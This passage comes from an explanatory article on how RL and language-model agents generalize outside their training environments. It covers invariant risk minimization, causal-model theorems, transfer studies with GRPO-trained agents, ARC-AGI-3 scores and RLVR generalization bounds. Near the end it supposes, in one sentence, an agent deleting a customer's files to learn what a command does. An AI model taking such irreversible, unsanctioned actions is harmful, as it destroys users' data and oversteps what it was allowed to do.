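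Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that this problem is general. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies between environments. If everything is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training environments, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best invariant predictor. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, the solution with the lowest error uses the varying features. An image might have thousands of varying features, so a developer would need thousands of environments.

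In the nonlinear case, even that many training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments, and all the features on other inputs. With 100 varying features, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on almost every input. If the varying features there point strongly to the wrong answer, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

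An artificial rule can have a low IRM penalty and still fail far from the training environments, so a low penalty guarantees nothing there. The same is true of several alternatives to IRM that Rosenfeld and colleagues examined. This does not prove that a real network would learn such a rule, and the network in the Colored MNIST experiment evidently did not.

Invariant methods also fail when a shortcut never varies in training. If colour had matched the label 80% of the time in both Colored MNIST environments, a rule based on colour would have satisfied the constraint and scored 80%, better than the 75% available from the digits. Similarly, an invariant method can't learn anything about the coin by comparing CoinRun levels if the coin never moves. Once a designer moves it in a few levels, ordinary training may be enough. Invariant methods are therefore most useful for shortcuts that vary between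 environments but still predict reward well in all of them. They also require someone to sort the data into environments between which the shortcut varies.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes research on this problem as a search for assumptions. A useful assumption must be approximately true of real tasks and strong enough to improve generalization. The assumptions in the linear theorems are strong enough to support a proof but are rarely true of camera images.

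### Testing representations on a robot finger

A developer can also measure how well a learned representation works when conditions change. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, using a three-jointed robot finger that had to reach for a cube or push it. They trained 240 encoders, networks that compress a camera image into ten numbers, on simulated pictures of cubes in eight colours. They then froze the encoders and used SAC to train 11,520 policies on top of them, with cubes in only four of those colours.

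In a disentangled representation, each number describes one property of the scene, such as the cube's colour or its horizontal position. Träuble and colleagues found only a weak link between disentanglement and success with the held-out colours, and the link disappeared when they compared encoders that were equally informative about the scene. Many researchers had expected disentangled representations to generalize best, because a policy could ignore the number for colour. Adding noise to the images while training the encoders helped with colours the encoders had never seen.

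A policy's training return predicted its return with the held-out colours, which the encoder had seen, but not with colours new to both the policy and the encoder. The researchers found a better predictor by training a small network to read the cube's position and other properties from the encoder's ten numbers. They trained it on pictures in some colours and measured its errors on pictures in others. When these errors were low, policies using that encoder tended to generalize. Training the small network took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach for the cube.

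Many policies still worked well after a change. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, every reaching policy got within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers then used the test with labelled pictures from the real robot to select 50 policies. About 80% of these got the real finger within 5 cm of green and blue cubes, without any domain randomization. However, reaching for a sphere takes almost the same movements as reaching for a cube, so these tests mostly measure whether the agent can still locate the object. The test used to select policies also requires labelled pictures that reflect the expected change, so researchers cannot use it to predict how policies will handle a change that nobody anticipated.

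### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

The invariant methods are meant to make an agent robust by finding causes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent could be robust without having learned about causes. They define a causal model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Such a model predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside, which a table of correlations does not.

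The theorem applies to an agent that observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a reward. The decision affects the reward but not the other variables. The shifts are interventions that fix a variable at some value, or change its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 5. A shift may also choose at random between several interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. The theorem also requires that no single policy is optimal under every distribution of the variables, since an agent with such a policy would not need to know anything about its environment.

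Richens and Everitt proved that in almost all such environments, the optimal decisions under all these shifts determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under the shifts.

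The proof treats the agent as a source of answers, and looks for the shifts at which its decision changes. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for taking a bridge that is open, 0 for taking one that is closed, and 0.6 for taking a longer route. An observer wants to know *q*, the probability that the bridge is open when the river is high. The observer tells the robot that the river will be made high with probability *m*, and that otherwise the bridge will be forced open. The bridge is then open with probability

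$$m\,q+(1-m).$$

An optimal robot takes the bridge as long as the probability that it is open exceeds 0.6. If the robot switches to the long route at *m* = 0.5, then *q* must be 0.2. The observer can ask a similar question about a low river, and if the answer differs, the river's level affects the bridge. If the robot's regret may be as high as 0.05, it might switch when the probability that the bridge is open is anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, so the observer learns only that *q* is between 0.1 and 0.3.

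"Learning a causal model" here means that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, even if no separate component of the agent's network represents it. The theorem requires low regret under an enormous set of shifts, covering every variable that influences the reward. An agent that copes with new wall colours and heavier blocks has not met that condition. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, such as Pong and most robot control. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to such tasks, because this restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

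Where the theorem applies, if the training data and the designer's assumptions together cannot identify the causal model, they cannot guarantee low regret under all the shifts. Even unlimited data from one unchanged environment are usually not enough to identify it. For example, such data can show how often a disease and a symptom occur together, but not which one causes the other. If the disease causes the symptom, a drug that suppresses the symptom does not treat the disease, and a medical program that had the direction wrong would stop treatment too early. The designer has to assume the direction or collect data in which someone has intervened.

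Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge. For example, if only the river's level can change, the delivery robot needs to know how often the bridge is open at each level, but not what makes the river rise.

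## Language-model agents in environments they were not trained on

Most agents in the earlier experiments started with random weights, so they could learn about causes only from their own training episodes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, exposes the model to facts about causes, such as that floods close bridges, before it takes its first action. Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which turns the model into an agent that can search the web, write programs or operate other software.

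### Rewards from an automatic checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's work. It might compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run tests on a piece of code. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the objective as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}_0,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

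where θ stands for the model's weights, *x* is a prompt from the training distribution $\mathcal{P}_0$, *y* is the model's response and *r* is the checker's reward. This is the average training return of a contextual MDP whose context is the prompt. Like the objectives of DQN, PPO and SAC, it has no term for prompts from anywhere else.

A popular algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which needs no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt *i* gets the advantage

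$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all the attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. GRPO then makes the successful responses more likely and the failed ones less likely, with a limit on each update like PPO's. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and fail practically every time, so pretraining has to supply the first successes.

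Pretraining also changes how researchers can test generalization. A CoinRun agent can output only 15 game actions, so it cannot be tested in a shopping environment. A language model reads and writes text in every environment, so researchers can train it in a simulated shop and test it in a simulated kitchen, even though the observations, actions, transitions and rewards all change at once. The natural baseline is the pretrained model's score before reinforcement learning, because the model may already be able to do part of the task. Researchers also can't easily be sure that a test environment is unfamiliar, since the pretraining text may have described it.

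### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 3 and 7 billion weights. They used five text environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid world.

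Within one environment, the training transferred well to tasks of a different difficulty. After training only on WebShop's easier tasks, the 7-billion-weight (7B) model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer to other environments was much weaker. These are the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
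|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 65.4 points and scores in the other environments by an average of 3.1. Across all five training environments, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. Most of the gain elsewhere came from BabyAI. In the other four test environments, training somewhere else raised scores by an average of only about 1.7 points.

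The largest transfer gain was 18.5 points, for a model trained in SearchQA and tested in WebShop. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details. An agent trained in ALFWorld did not develop this skill and got stuck in SearchQA, repeating nearly the same search and getting the same results. ALFWorld was also hard to transfer to, perhaps because it responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no hint about what to try instead.

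Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list, which most of the other environments do not provide. If so, the list was a shortcut like the opponent's paddle in Pong, helpful in training and missing in the test. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation. The 3B model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

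### Adding more training environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually kept most of what it had learned in the first environment. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost unchanged, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training in TextCraft alone. Some pairs did worse, such as TextCraft followed by SearchQA, which lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6.

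Training in a second environment barely raised the agent's average score in environments it had still not seen. Across all 20 pairs and the three remaining environments for each, scores averaged 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The results varied widely between pairs. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than training in either alone, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score to 49.7, compared with 67.0 for the untrained model.

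The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, but one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that the first order works as a curriculum, because BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little.

Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. Both methods gave good and broadly similar scores in every environment. Mixed training is therefore a practical way to get one agent that can do several known jobs. But training in all five left no unseen environment for testing transfer, so these scores measure performance on new tasks in familiar environments.

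### The generalization tax

A second study found that reinforcement learning in one environment usually lowered scores in the others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). In SciWorld, the model's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, as one would expect when almost every attempt in a group fails. They therefore first trained it to imitate recorded runs. The success rates after this warm-up and 150 further steps of reinforcement learning were, in percent:

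| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after the warm-up) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. Xi and colleagues reported mostly positive results, and the difference may come partly from the starting points. The warm-up had included runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, so a lower score there means the model lost something it had practised. Only Sokoban was missing from the warm-up. The studies also used different models.

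Liu and colleagues found that losses in other environments tended to be smaller when the training environment had more information in each state and required more complex planning. They measured information by the length of the state's description, and planning complexity by the number of steps an attempt takes, counting failures as 50 steps. Training on ALFWorld, which has the shortest descriptions at about 1,600 characters, caused the largest losses. WebShop's descriptions are about twice as long, but its tasks need less planning. Sokoban and SciWorld rank fairly high on both measures and caused smaller losses.

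Realism seemed to matter less. Training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles preserved more of the model's ability in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's chores are much more like laboratory work. But when Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training to 300 steps, the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, about the same as after ALFWorld training. Four environments are also too few to separate the effects of two properties from those of the environments' other differences, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

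They therefore changed one of the properties by adding irrelevant text to the state in half of the training episodes, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. The task stayed the same. In 15 comparisons in environments outside training, the added text raised the score in 11, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. After WebShop training, for example, it raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%. But this was the only one of the 15 scores that ended higher than before reinforcement learning, so the added text mostly reduced how far scores fell. The method resembles domain randomization, and the benefit may come from the variety of the added text rather than its length.

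The warm-up limited the drop in scores in the environments it covered but led to a drop in Sokoban, the one it left out. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score stayed at about 12.5% without the warm-up but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

Writing out reasoning before each action also helped in most cases. A model trained in ALFWorld after the warm-up scored 30.5% in WebShop if it reasoned step by step, and 1.0% if it trained and acted without reasoning. Reasoning made much less difference in ALFWorld, where one of the two starting models did slightly better without it. A developer who tested only in the training environment might therefore have turned reasoning off to save computation.

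In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the brittleness of such agents to learning from reward, because the agents learn which actions are rewarded but little about what those actions do. Training a 7B model to also predict the next observation raised its success rate in WebShop from 66.5% to 70.5%. Because the model was both trained and tested in WebShop, the result does not show whether learning about consequences helps in a new environment.

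### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

These experiments used small models and very few training environments. The strongest models have had much broader training, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how they cope with unfamiliar games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions. Nobody tells it the rules, what the shapes represent or how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent has to explore, build a model of the game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

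The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing it for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Because the score depends on efficiency, it is not the percentage of levels completed.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. Zeng and colleagues give the best verified scores for March and July, and ARC Prize published those for September. In November, TecStudio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure for the model's score on the standard setup (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

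| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in their harness, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its actions to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

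The newer model must account for much of the improvement behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, although Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly matters, since OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score. But three times GPT-5.6's score on the standard setup is still far below 99.9%, and the standard score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September.

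A more elaborate harness raised the older models' scores more. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% without it. When a game scored below 80, the procedure reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, which biases the overall score upward.

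Newer results come from a separate contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won its ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results the foundation released on December 4. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Its weights were not trained on the test games.

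The agent learned about each new game entirely through its notes and context. The robot hand with the Rubik's Cube also adapted with fixed weights and a changing memory, but it adjusted to a slightly different cube, while these agents work out the rules of a game. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for recording a game's rules and state. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

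It is harder to establish how far the games were outside the training distribution. The public games had been available for months, and the games used for official scores have the same format and designers. The official games would be more familiar to a model trained on many similar games than to a person. Whether any developer trained a model this way cannot be determined from the scores. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written at the model's release, Marcus (2026) complained that little was known about how it worked.

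### A proved bound for a language model

The work of Zhu and colleagues provides guarantees for RLVR, though for much smaller models. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, like the certificates for the drone and the car, but measure how far training has moved the model by the length of the update's description. Suppose someone already has the pretrained model and needs *C* bits of data to reconstruct the trained one. There are *m* training prompts, the model answers each of them *n* times, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution is at least the measured accuracy minus

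$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The prior assigns higher probability to shorter descriptions, so a model with a shorter description has a smaller penalty. Long descriptions make the bound vacuous. With 456,285 mathematics prompts and 64 answers to each, an update that takes a million bits to describe has a penalty of about 0.98. Ordinary reinforcement learning can change billions of weights, which would take far more bits to describe.

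Zhu and colleagues therefore made the update extremely small. They first trained a teacher with RLVR in the usual way, starting from a model with 4 billion weights. They then trained a student from the same starting model to imitate the teacher's choice of tokens, adjusting only 3,984 numbers. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The bound does not depend on how training found the update, so the teacher's size does not weaken it. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

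Checking every prompt 64 times would be expensive, so they measured accuracy on 4,096 of them, which adds about 2 percentage points to the penalty. With δ at 0.05, their formula gives these totals:

| Type of task | Training prompts | Description of the update | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
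| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the measured accuracy of the model before training, so the students had provably learned something that works on new prompts from the same source. Part of what they learned may be the required answer format, because the checkers can reject a correct answer in the wrong form. Zhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that such small updates are enough for models hundreds of times larger.

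The guarantee covers only new prompts from the training distribution. A second theorem covers a different distribution 𝒬, but it requires *m′* prompts drawn from 𝒬 and a checker that can score the model's answers to them. If nobody used these prompts to choose the model, its true accuracy on 𝒬 is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than its measured accuracy on them minus

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m'}},$$

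where *n′* is the number of answers per prompt. With 64 answers to each and δ at 0.05, the penalty is 15.3 points for 100 prompts and 2.4 points for 4,096.

This formula is essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to a held-out test. It includes neither the training accuracy nor the description length, so it would give the same penalty for a model that had never trained on anything related. Performance on the old distribution therefore contributes nothing to the guarantee on the new one. The theorem is still useful when a developer can collect prompts from the new setting and check the answers automatically, but it cannot provide a guarantee before the developer has collected them.

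Zhu and colleagues used it to test each student on the three other types of task. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's measured accuracy. The largest improvement was 25.9 points, for the student trained on mathematics and tested on general knowledge. Both types of task require the final answer in the same kind of box, so some of this improvement may also come from formatting. The student trained on database queries did worst on mathematics, where its guaranteed accuracy was 4 points below the untrained model's score.

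### Does broad training make guarantees unnecessary?

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores supports an argument from scale, which holds that a model trained on enough kinds of text and tasks will rarely meet anything completely new, and can experiment until it understands the situation when it does. On this view, the weak transfer that Xi and Liu and their colleagues found comes from training small models in one or two environments. Developers could do without guarantees, just as people hire an experienced driver without proof that the driver can handle every road.

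Being able to experiment solves part of the two-door problem. If the agent can open one door, see that it is wrong and try the other, it does not need to know in advance where the exit is. ARC-AGI-3 rewards this kind of exploration, since a wrong guess only adds some extra actions. Exploration helps much less when the first mistake cannot be undone, for example when an agent deletes a customer's files to find out what a command does.

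The opposing argument is that success in tested environments does not guarantee any level of success in untested ones. Suppose a model solves all of 100 games drawn independently from one source. This result gives 95% confidence that it would solve at least 97% of further games from that source. It guarantees nothing about games from a different source, however large the model is, because a new game could look like a tested one but reward the opposite action, as in the two-door example.

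That is mathematically correct, but it applies equally to the experienced driver, and it does not imply that the model will fail. Trusting either one means assuming that new situations will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter. This assumption can be reasonable without being provable, and a long record of success in varied environments is evidence for it.

The best evidence of generalization comes from the first scores on a new benchmark, before developers can prepare for it. The leading models of March 2026 had very broad training, yet the best scored 0.51% on games that people could solve. The standard harness probably understated their ability, as OpenAI's later experiment suggests, but anyone who had relied on their earlier successes to predict how they would do on these games would still have been badly wrong. The 100% in November came after eight months in which developers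 could study the public games and improve both models and harnesses. It is strong evidence that developers can close a gap they know about, but weaker evidence of how models will perform in an environment nobody has prepared for.

Marcus says the key unknown is how robust GPT-6 Astra's ability is, and he predicts many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Some of these tasks have no automatic checker, so a developer may have neither a verifiable reward to train on nor the scored samples that Zhu and colleagues' second theorem requires.
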